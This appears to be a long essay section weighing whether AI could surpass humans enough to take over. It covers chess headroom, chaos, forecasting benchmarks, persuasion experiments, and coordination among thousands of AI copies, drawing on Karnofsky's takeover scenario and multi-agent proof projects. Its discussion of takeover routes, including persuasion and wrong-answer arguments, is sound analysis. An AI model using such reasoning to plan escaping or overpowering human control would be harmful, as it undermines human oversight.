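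The tests also differ in what counts as a right answer. TasteVal uses the result of the experiment, while TASTE uses the opinions of experts. A model with better judgement than the experts would therefore lose marks on TASTE wherever it disagreed with them. This probably isn't the main reason for the low scores, since a model with excellent judgement should still agree with confident experts more often than chance. But the gap between 60 and 77 percent measures disagreement with the experts, which is only a rough guide to how much worse the model's choices would turn out.

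### From mathematics to other fields

Mathematics suits AI unusually well. Mathematicians write down most of what they know, so a model can learn a larger share of their knowledge from text than of a surgeon's. A proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can check it within hours, so a model can make thousands of attempts and discard the failures with little effort. Success under these conditions is strong evidence that AI systems can find and connect ideas that people missed, and some of that ability should carry over to fields with similar conditions.

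AI can solve some unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, cites a test of 50 such problems that a world expert could typically solve in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 98 percent of the answers right, at a cost of less than three dollars per problem. However, someone had already chosen the problems and stated them clearly, and they had definite answers.

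Many important tasks offer no quick, clear test of an answer. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, point out that much of the work people hope AI will do on managing AI's own risks has no practical way to test an answer against results. It calls for the kind of argument found in philosophy, where able people disagree for centuries. Proving a thousand theorems is weak evidence of good judgement in such work. It is also weak evidence of good judgement in choosing an economic policy or an approach to a disease, where results may take decades to appear and will be partly due to other causes.

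New theorems also don't by themselves have the kind of effects that the argument from human success is about. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. Aaronson was confident that some uses would follow if people came to understand the new ideas, because advances in mathematics eventually lead to advances in the rest of science and technology. This has often taken a long time, in large part because people had to learn the mathematics, notice a use for it and build something. An AI could greatly shorten the first two steps, but a bridge that uses the idea would still have to be built, and a drug would still have to go through trials.

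## How far ability can rise above the human level

AI systems have now solved mathematical problems that every human who tried them had failed to solve, so human ability isn't the upper limit in mathematics. But the scale premise covers much more than mathematics, and a machine can far outperform people at a task only if a far better performance is possible. Writers on AI call the gap between the best human performance and the best possible one *headroom*.

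### Why headroom differs from task to task

A careful ten-year-old can play tic-tac-toe as well as any superintelligence could, because either player can always force a draw. Grace uses the game as the standard example of a task that leaves no room to improve on human performance. Many designs also have little room for improvement. Most of a fork's value comes from having prongs on the end of a handle, and Grace supposes forks are already 95 percent as good as they could be. A brilliant designer might find the remaining improvements very quickly, but they would make the fork only about 5 percent better.

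Other tasks leave little room to outperform humans because they are too hard for anyone. Some problems take so much computing that even a huge computer soon reaches its limit, and in some systems tiny errors grow until prediction fails. Grace thinks AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can.

Contests are different because success depends on being better than the opponent. A fork can be good enough that improving it hardly matters, but a general or a stock trader gains from being slightly better than a rival, however good both of them are. An AI could therefore beat humans in contests without increasing what there is to win. If both sides have AI, the gains may cancel out. Grace imagines superb virtual prosecutors facing superb virtual defence lawyers, with the same verdicts as before. Contests matter a great deal to the argument from human success, since power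 includes getting one's way against resistance.

Grace also expects headroom wherever humans use clumsy methods. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so someone could have predicted before calculators existed that machines would be much faster at arithmetic. Grace gives macroeconomics as another example, because Grace's own thinking about it seems to rely on intuitions for dealing with water. Overall, Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom but that nobody has established how much there is in the tasks that matter.

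### Brains and computers

The brain's physical limits suggest that ability could rise far above the human level. Neurons are ten million times slower than chips, and Carlsmith notes that the brain also has only about 100 billion of them and runs on about 20 watts. It tires after hours, wears out after decades and has to contain its own means of repair. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Carlsmith concludes that human cognitive abilities are nowhere near a hard limit. Heninger and Johnson argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that some abilities have low ceilings, but even they find it suspicious to assume that humans are close to the maximum possible intelligence.

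The ratio of ten million is a poor guide to the size of the advantage, because a brain's neurons all work at once. One way to estimate the brain's total computing power is to multiply the number of connections between neurons by how often neurons fire. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, which also published Grace's essay, gives a range of 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second for estimates of this kind. A single modern AI chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup>, which is between a hundredth of a brain's computing power and a thousand times as much. Estimates that include the chemistry inside neurons are far higher, and most neuroscientists in one informal poll thought a full simulation would need between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second.

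More computing power does not guarantee better answers. The IBM computer Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. A modern chess program on an ordinary desktop examines far fewer but would easily beat Deep Blue, because it is much better at judging which positions are good. A faster machine that runs the same method on the same information reaches the same answer sooner. This helps a lot when a project is limited by thinking time, but it cannot correct a wrong method or supply a crucial missing fact.

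Evidence about how much headroom there is therefore has to come from particular tasks.

### How much room chess leaves

Chess is one of the few activities where someone can try to measure headroom, because players have numerical ratings and perfect play exists in principle. In the Elo system, a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If one player has a rating *d* points below another's, the weaker player's expected score per game is:

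expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>)

Players with equal ratings each expect half a point per game. Every 400 rating points of difference multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so a player rated 400 points lower expects about 9 percent of the game points. At a difference of 700, the odds are 10<sup>1.75</sup>, or about 56 to 1, so the weaker player expects 1/57 of the game points, or about 1.7 percent.

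In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding uses chess ratings to argue against a popular picture of intelligence that puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, with future AI far above them both. A beginner has a rating of about 300, an "Expert" has at least 2000, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would rate about 3600, which would put the best human about 700 points below perfection and more than 2,500 points above a beginner. Computers also took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating Kasparov, while their computing power grew a millionfold.

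Estimates near 3600 come from extending the trend that better players make smaller mistakes. In one large sample of games, players rated 2200 lost about 0.088 of a pawn per move, and players rated 2700 lost about 0.057. A straight line through such figures reaches zero error at around 3570. A rougher argument gives almost the same answer. If a player rated 2800 could draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent and lost the rest, they would score 1 percent, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 800 points.

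One method depends on how often a player rated 2800 could draw against perfect play, which nobody knows. The other used a chess program to identify mistakes, so zero error only meant agreeing with that program, which today's programs would beat. In *Estimated Elo Perfect Play*, a discussion on a forum for chess programmers, KWRegan wrote that average error per move and another common indicator give "wildly different answers".

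Chess programs have since passed a rating of 3600. In May 2026 Stockfish 17.1 was rated 3792 on a list by CCRL (2026), a project that runs matches between chess programs. Some programs have passed 4000 in Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* lists Reckless at 4101 and Stockfish 18 at 4093.

These figures suggest that the estimates near 3600 were too low, but they don't prove it by themselves. The programs earned their ratings by playing other programs, and Elo ratings measure differences within a group of players, so 3792 among programs need not mean the same as 3792 among humans. Fischer Random is also a different game. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* discusses the chess journalist Frederic Friedel's figure of roughly 4000, which seems to be an estimate of the rating an essentially unbeatable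 machine would have on the human scale.

The only strict upper limit on chess ratings is too high to be useful. With about 35 legal moves at each of 40 turns, a program that picks its moves at random should play a perfect game by luck at least once in about 10<sup>62</sup> games. This puts perfect play no more than about 25,000 Elo points above random play.

Vinding's comparison still holds with a higher estimate of the ceiling. If the ceiling were 4000, perfect play would be about 1,100 points above Carlsen, less than half the gap between Carlsen and a beginner. The ceiling would have to be nearly 5500 for the two gaps to be equal. However, much of the gap between Carlsen and a beginner comes from practice.

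A gap that looks small on this scale can still mean near-certain defeat. A player who is 700 points behind and never wins can expect three or four draws in a hundred games. At 1,100 points behind, the expected score is about 0.2 percent. A beginner's expected score against the same opponent would be nearly three million times lower, but the grandmaster would still almost certainly lose the match. Vinding's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would be as far beyond human understanding as people are beyond that of chimpanzees, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could beat us.

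Both sides in chess start with the same pieces, but a grandmaster given an extra queen would expect to beat any program in a slow game. Even a huge advantage in skill can therefore be too small to overcome a disadvantage in resources.

### Chaos

A chess player knows exactly what each move will do to the board. Most real plans depend on systems that are harder to predict, and some of these are *chaotic*, meaning that small uncertainties about their present state grow exponentially.

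Suppose the error in a forecast doubles in every period of length *T*. If the initial measurement is wrong by *e* and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches *E*, the forecast lasts for:

useful time = *T* × log<sub>2</sub>(*E*/*e*)

Making the measurement a thousand times more precise extends the prediction by log<sub>2</sub>(1,000), or about ten, doubling times, and making it a million times more precise extends it by about twenty. Quantum physics limits how precisely anyone can know the position and motion of an atom, so some uncertainty always remains. Heninger and Johnson argue that this limits how far ahead any intelligence can predict, however much computing power it has.

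In Heninger's (2023) pinball example, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 240 million, enough to turn an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would let someone predict only about four more bounces. In weather forecasting, detailed simulations become less accurate after about ten days than a forecast of the usual weather for that time of year.

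Human brains may be partly chaotic as well. AI Impacts reports that chaos in neurons typically magnifies errors within a second, so where it affects behaviour, even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original. No intelligence could therefore plan in detail the long chains of events that appear in some stories about superintelligence. In one such story, an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, and the chain of events that follows ends with nanofactories (hypothetical machines that build things from individual molecules) able to kill everyone.

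Chaos is less of an obstacle to ordinary plans. We can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though we can't forecast whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. Averages are often predictable when individual events aren't, although in some chaotic systems the averages also shift unpredictably.

*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would also rule out human success, yet humans carry out ambitious plans in the same chaotic world. Chaos would leave little room to exceed human ability only if people had already found nearly all the patterns that exist. That is hard to show, and it would also imply that human science is nearly finished. This seems logically right to me, but it only shifts the burden of proof, since nobody has measured how many useful patterns remain.

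Another reply is that an agent can steer a system it can't predict. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that expert pinball players try to keep the ball where they can control it. A double pendulum is a standard example of a chaotic system, but engineers can hold it upright by vibrating it rapidly. Someone who keeps correcting a system's course only needs to predict it until the next correction.

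Steering also has limits, since it works only with constant access to the system. Another commenter adds that opponents who react quickly can cancel out a small push, and can make themselves harder to predict by basing some decisions on random numbers. Chaos thus makes it implausible that an AI could take over the world by saying one clever thing and then waiting, but it does much less to limit an AI that can keep watching and acting.

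The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman go further, arguing that long-term goals depend on rough rules of thumb, so extra intelligence helps less with them than with short-term goals. They cite the Swedish test scores, in which doctors and lawyers outscored mayors and chief executives. On this view, an AI running a company might have little advantage over a human chief executive with AI advisers. AI Impacts doubts this conclusion because the scores could equally reflect a trade-off between intelligence and charisma, and because unpredictability reduces the benefit of extra intelligence without removing it.

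### Problems that outgrow any computer

Some problems are out of reach even for someone who has all the information. Suppose a factory has 50 switches that affect one another in ways nobody understands, and the only way to find the best setting is to try all 2<sup>50</sup> combinations, about a quadrillion. Each added switch doubles the number of combinations, so a computer twice as fast can handle 51 switches in the same time. A computer ten million times faster, which is how much faster chips are than neurons, can handle only 73.

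A better method can sometimes avoid this. If the switches turn out to fall into ten independent groups of five, someone can test each group separately, and 320 trials are enough. A more intelligent system should be good at finding this kind of structure. For many important problems, though, nobody has found a fast method or proved that none exists. For a few, such as perfect play in a version of chess on boards of any size, mathematicians have proved that the computing time must grow exponentially.

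A problem can be impossible to solve exactly and still leave plenty of room above the human level, because a good answer is often enough. A delivery driver with 70 stops has more possible routes than there are atoms in the observable universe, but ordinary software can usually find one within a few percent of the shortest. Nobody has worked out the best move in every chess position, but Stockfish plays far better than any human. The exceptions are problems where an almost correct answer is useless, such as guessing the key to a cipher.

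### Forecasting

Generals, investors and governments depend on forecasts, so an AI that could predict events much better than people would have an important source of power. Researchers usually compare AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), averaged over many questions. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster would score 0.

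In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate at which they would match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. About two years earlier, the median member of the public had still ranked ahead of every model. AI systems crossed the range from ordinary people to experts much faster in forecasting than in chess, so chess is a doubtful guide to how wide that range is in general.

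Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals who mostly worked alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams. Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems mainly copy the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

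One tournament avoids the complaint about old human forecasts by using new ones. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in a summer 2026 contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The difference was far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

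In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville wrote that they were close and that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the public leaderboard supports this assessment, since a bot was in first place that August.

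Whether AI can go much further is less clear. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 and found that none had beaten the market prices they were shown, after correcting for the number of comparisons. The two that came closest were the leading AI system and the superforecasters' median. Prices combine what many people know, so they are hard to beat. Some of the remaining error must come from events nobody could have foreseen, but no one knows how much. So far, AI has been catching up with the best human forecasters, which supports the scale premise much less than its results in mathematics do.

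### Persuasion

An AI that could talk people into almost anything would need few other tools, but AI Impacts suspects that the ceiling on persuasion is fairly low. If no one can simulate a particular person's brain, an AI can't test thousands of arguments on a simulation to find one that works, so it would have to rely on general knowledge of what moves people, as human persuaders do. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion replies that humans manipulate one another all the time using only that knowledge.

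Experiments give some support to both views. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Models became up to 51 percent more persuasive when trained specifically to persuade, and up to 27 percent more persuasive when given instructions on how to argue. Tailoring the argument to the individual made much less difference. The most persuasive models offered the most facts and evidence, but their claims were less accurate. These results fit the view that AI persuades through generally effective arguments, without detailed predictions of how one person will react.

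In another 2025 study, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues compared AI directly with human persuaders, whom they paid for convincing quiz takers to choose right or wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, persuaded more quiz takers than the humans did, whether it argued for right answers or wrong ones.

People are harder to persuade when they have already made up their minds. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that conversations with AI before the 2024 American presidential election moved voters by at most about four points on a 100-point scale towards the candidate they opposed. In Canada and Poland the shift was about ten points. Even a four-point shift could decide a close election, but it falls far short of controlling what people think.

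All these models are well behind those of late 2026, so current systems can probably do at least as well. But the studies mostly measured what volunteers said soon after a conversation, and getting someone to hand over money or break a rule at work is harder. People may also adapt. Grace describes a possible future with little headroom, in which advertisements get much better but people soon get much better at resisting them. People who knew they were talking to a powerful AI could also ask another AI for advice.

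### Mistakes on easy questions

The systems that solve open problems in mathematics still make mistakes that a child wouldn't. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each group was based on a question that at least one of five models had got wrong.

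The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to about 86 percent when they had to be right across repeated attempts and all the variants in a group. Because the researchers chose questions that had caused trouble, the models are probably more reliable on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested models on 2,876 questions about visual tasks that people find easy and also found consistent weaknesses.

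Small error rates matter in long plans. If a system gets each step of a 100-step plan right 98 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it will complete the plan without a mistake only about 13 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, the figure rises to about 90 percent. A system that notices and repairs its mistakes can do much better, but mistakes are difficult to notice if they come from faulty observations.

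These failures show how uneven current systems are. They can't reflect a ceiling on intelligence, since people count coffee mugs easily. But an opponent can exploit a weakness even in a system that is superhuman on average. In 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human professional, in 14 of 15 games. He used a tactic that another computer program had found by searching for KataGo's weaknesses. He slowly surrounded a group of KataGo's stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere on the board, and KataGo did not defend them until it was too late.

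## How well many AI systems can work together

Pelrine could probably have beaten a committee of a thousand copies of KataGo as well, because all of them would have overlooked the same danger. A thousand human professionals would have played worse on most moves, but one of them might have noticed the danger and warned the others. People built their cities, dams and vaccines together, so the argument from human success should compare a society of AIs with a society of humans.

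### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that they far outperform any existing group in many fields. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks much better, roughly as a person does compared with a chimpanzee. Bostrom expects that any of the three could eventually build the other two.

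Each form suits a different kind of problem. Numbers help when a group can split a job into parts and work on them side by side. They help much less when each step depends on the one before, as the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence and *n* equal workers divide the rest, the job gets faster by a factor of:

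speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

When 5 percent of a task must be done in sequence, 20 workers finish about ten times as fast as one, and a thousand workers finish 19.6 times as fast. Adding more workers can never make the work 20 times as fast. Faster workers can get past this limit if the sequential part consists of thinking, so a group of AIs that is both large and fast could gain more than it would from size alone. Some problems can't be solved by adding workers or speed. For example, a million chimpanzees would not discover calculus, however long they had.

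### The Manhattan Project

Grace objects that people often imagine one clever machine doing what only a society has ever done. About 100,000 people worked for several years on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. One of them was the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, and the work still took years. Grace thinks a few individuals may have saved the project from needing twice the labour, though these were more likely the people who ran it than the scientists. In Grace's view, people are wrong "by a factor of about a hundred thousand" if they expect a machine somewhat cleverer than one person to invent better weapons than such a project could.

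That factor is too large if it is meant to measure thinking. Most of the 100,000 people built and operated the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, while the scientists and engineers numbered in the thousands. An AI would therefore have to match the thinking of fewer people, but it would still need the plants.

Grace allows for fields in which results depend entirely on the few most able people. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, humanity as a whole can't solve one either. The first AI that does has then overtaken both the best human and the entire species in one small step. This is a reason for caution in generalizing from the open problems that AI solved in 2026, since an AI that surpasses all mathematicians at a proof won't necessarily surpass all engineers at an industrial programme.

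The objection is also weaker against large numbers of AIs. Grace accepts that AI systems with slightly more total ability than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but that systems equal to a million present-day civilisations probably could. How much thinking AI systems can do in total is an empirical question, and Grace complains that the usual arguments leave it out.

### How many copies could run

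In the 2022 post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of the first human-level AI system could be run. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trains that system will already have the computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumed that the system would arrive around 2036, take 10<sup>30</sup> operations to train and need 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second to run. The computing used to train it would then be enough to run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years, or to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That would be more than a thousand times the staff of Google, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

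The calculation was meant to show the scale, and its result depends entirely on the two inputs. If training the system took only a thousandth as much computing and running each copy took the same amount as before, developers could run 300,000 copies instead of 300 million. Lower training requirements would therefore bring human-level AI sooner, but with fewer copies at first.

Fewer AI copies can do the same amount of thinking if they run faster. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a powerful model will be able to run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. Three million copies at 100 times human speed would do as much thinking in a year as Karnofsky's 300 million at human speed. Amodei adds that the physical world, or the software the copies use, may respond too slowly for them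 to work at that pace.

According to more recent figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6 times in a year, while the raw computing power behind it grew only 2.6 times. If capacity kept growing at that rate, it would be almost 100 times larger in three years. But the pace may not last, and sales of new AI computing power are already growing more slowly than in 2023. The capacity is also spread over many companies and millions of users, so no single project could use more than a fraction of it.

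*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, doubts that anyone would know how to manage hundreds of millions of radically new workers who all arrived within a year or so, or that many industries could use them. Its author, a self-described non-specialist, still finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible without such large numbers. AIs could do much of the managing, but then how well they coordinate matters more than how many there are.

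### What copies gain and what they share

A copied model needs no schooling, so a group of AIs can grow or shrink much faster than a human organisation. If a company needs 5,000 extra chemists on Monday and none on Tuesday, it can run copies for just that day. The copies can also read one another's notes almost immediately.

However, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that an agent spends about as much effort explaining the background to a task as doing it. People in organisations hold long meetings before they start because doing the work takes much more effort than talking about it. Agents have less reason to hold such meetings, so the best way to organise them may be quite different from how a company is organised.

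Copies also tend to think alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started building a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their first piece of work the same name. In another, agents could write any short story they liked, and several in different runs chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents each to make something impressive, more than half chose one of two programming projects. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

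This sameness makes a group of copies much less useful as a panel of judges. Suppose *n* copies each estimate some quantity, such as the cost of a bridge, and the group takes the average. Let σ² be the variance of each copy's error, a measure of how far off it tends to be, and let ρ be the correlation between any two errors. ρ is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average is then:

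σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

For *m* completely independent judges it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the copies are worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Worth of 100 copies | Worth of 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

If the correlation ρ between the copies' errors is only 0.1, 10,000 copies are worth about ten independent judges, and the last 9,900 copies add less than one. A group of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent judges.

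Human judges make correlated errors too, since they read the same newspapers and learned from the same textbooks. Nobody has a general figure for ρ among people or AI systems, and it will differ between questions. Using models from several companies should lower ρ, but perhaps not by much. In the 2025 paper *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

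The formula applies to copies that all answer the same question, so it doesn't limit how much copies can do when they divide up the work. If 10,000 copies each translate a different chapter, they produce 10,000 translated chapters, even though they are identical. Human organisations also get most of their power from dividing work. A shipyard, for example, employs thousands of people to do different jobs.

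Shared errors still reduce quality. Suppose a translator misreads one idiom in twenty and an independent checker misses one in twenty of those mistakes. One idiom in 400 is wrong in the printed book. If the checker is a copy that misreads the same idioms as the translator, one in twenty is still wrong. A group of copies therefore needs a way to check its work that isn't prone to the same errors.

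### The large teams of 2026

Until recently, people knew little about how large teams of AIs behave. In 2026, several of these teams completed projects that would have taken people years. All of the projects were in mathematics.

The biggest of these teams worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In September, a team of roughly 10,000 agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the proof took about 88 hours, and a computer-checked version took another 17. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, roughly the length of a million novels. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed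 by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the work cost millions of dollars.

If all 10,000 agents ran for the whole 88 hours, these totals mean that each sent about three messages an hour and wrote some 40 tokens a second, perhaps a dozen times the pace of ordinary speech. On average, an agent wrote 48,000 tokens for every message it sent, so unless the messages were very long, most of the effort went into separate work rather than discussion.

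People contributed to the result, but how much is disputed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had also been working on the problem with a colleague and AI tools. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard rumours of their work and then focused on the outside force, a part of the problem that others had mostly ignored. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Axios reports that, according to OpenAI, the effort began after its researchers heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved.

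If Buckmaster is right, the team finished in 88 hours partly because of other people's discoveries. Knowing that a problem can be solved, and roughly where to look, saves a lot of searching. The agents would still have had to find and complete a proof that the best mathematicians had failed to find.

The two runs on Fermat's Last Theorem are better evidence about coordination, because Anthropic gave the same task to different teams. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and the agents had to turn a version of it into computer-checkable Lean code. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of agents did this in 11 days, using 13 million lines of code.

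The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated work, according to *Prove2Me* (2026) by DAPLab, the Columbia University group behind the platform of the same name. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, which kept a shared map linking every statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. An agent could look up which pieces were ready and start on one. Humans occasionally commented on priorities, but Anthropic reports that they wrote no mathematics apart from a one-line statement of the goal.

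Two months later, 1,000 agents did the job again in 28.7 hours without the platform or a researcher to direct them. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) describes how one agent led and 999 helped, and how they claimed tasks and left notes in an ordinary shared database. The team used a third as many tokens as the first team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. Earlier runs had put the whole team on a single machine, and more than half of those with 100 agents had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, storage or processing power. Each of the 1,000 agents therefore got its own small virtual machine.

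The comparison can't show how much faster a thousand agents are than fifty, because the second team had other advantages. If "dozens" means about 50, the second team was twenty times as large and nine times as fast. But its agents also ran on a newer model, and Anthropic gave them a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 results that the first team had already proved. The comparison does show that a thousand agents can work together for a day without getting in each other's way too badly, which the first attempts didn't manage with dozens.

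Human direction played a larger part in the work on finite simple groups, the building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians took decades and some 15,000 pages to prove which of these groups exist. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. The project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, names 31 human contributors and shows the blueprint they gave the agents at the start. The work exposed a problem in one published argument, and the new proof uses a different argument there.

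Both of these theorems already had proofs. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to put Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The result is still quite good evidence about whether AIs can organise a large job, since keeping 29,500 intermediate theorems consistent with one another takes serious organisation.

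### Why proofs are easier to share

Writing mathematical proofs in the proof checker Lean avoids most of the usual difficulties of teamwork. A theorem's statement specifies exactly what the agent working on it has to prove. Once Lean accepts the proof, every other agent can rely on it without trusting its author or reading the details. Lean rejects a faulty proof even if a hundred copies of the same agent all miss the error, so the mistake can't spread to other agents' work.

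Hardly any other work is like this. When one department of a hospital relies on another, nobody can run a program to confirm that the other has done its part properly. Software comes closer, because programmers can test whether a component works, but a program can pass all its tests and still be unpleasant to use.

In Anthropic's game experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a browser. All the games were bad. They didn't run at a speed people could follow, and nobody could make sense of their controls. Assigning roles, or appointing one agent as chief executive, made little difference. With the older models, the share of proposed changes that got into the finished program fell steeply as the groups grew, because changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Two of the newer models mostly avoided conflicts by having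 each agent keep to its own files. Only the newest, Sonnet 5, often worked on shared files and still got its changes accepted.

The quality of the game depended on taste as well as coordination, so better teamwork alone might not have made it good. But the experiment is probably more like ordinary projects than the proofs are, because nobody could say in advance exactly what a good result would be.

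### How teams of agents fail

Research on smaller teams suggests that adding agents can help a great deal or do harm, depending on the task. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers beat a single agent by 90.2 percent on an internal test of research questions, and did especially well when the helpers could pursue separate lines of inquiry. Later that year Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. A team with a central coordinator did about 81 percent better than one agent at financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than one agent. Amdahl's formula predicts only that extra workers will help little on sequential tasks. It leaves out the effort of coordinating, which caused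 these losses.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues studied records of failed tasks from several popular systems and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: badly designed roles or instructions, agents ignoring or misunderstanding one another, and a lack of proper checks on the finished work. Human teams fail in all these ways too. The systems ran on models that are now well out of date, and the game experiment suggests that better models have since fixed some of the faults.

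Failure to pool information is harder to fix. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and these private facts together pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. With most models, groups chose correctly only 17 to 36 percent of the time, while groups of Mythos 5, the best model tested, reached about 85 percent. Psychologists have found the same weakness in human groups, which tend to discuss what everyone already knows, so the gap between current AIs and people may be small here. But the agents often failed to exchange facts even though they could do so easily, so the advantage one might expect from fast communication hasn't appeared.

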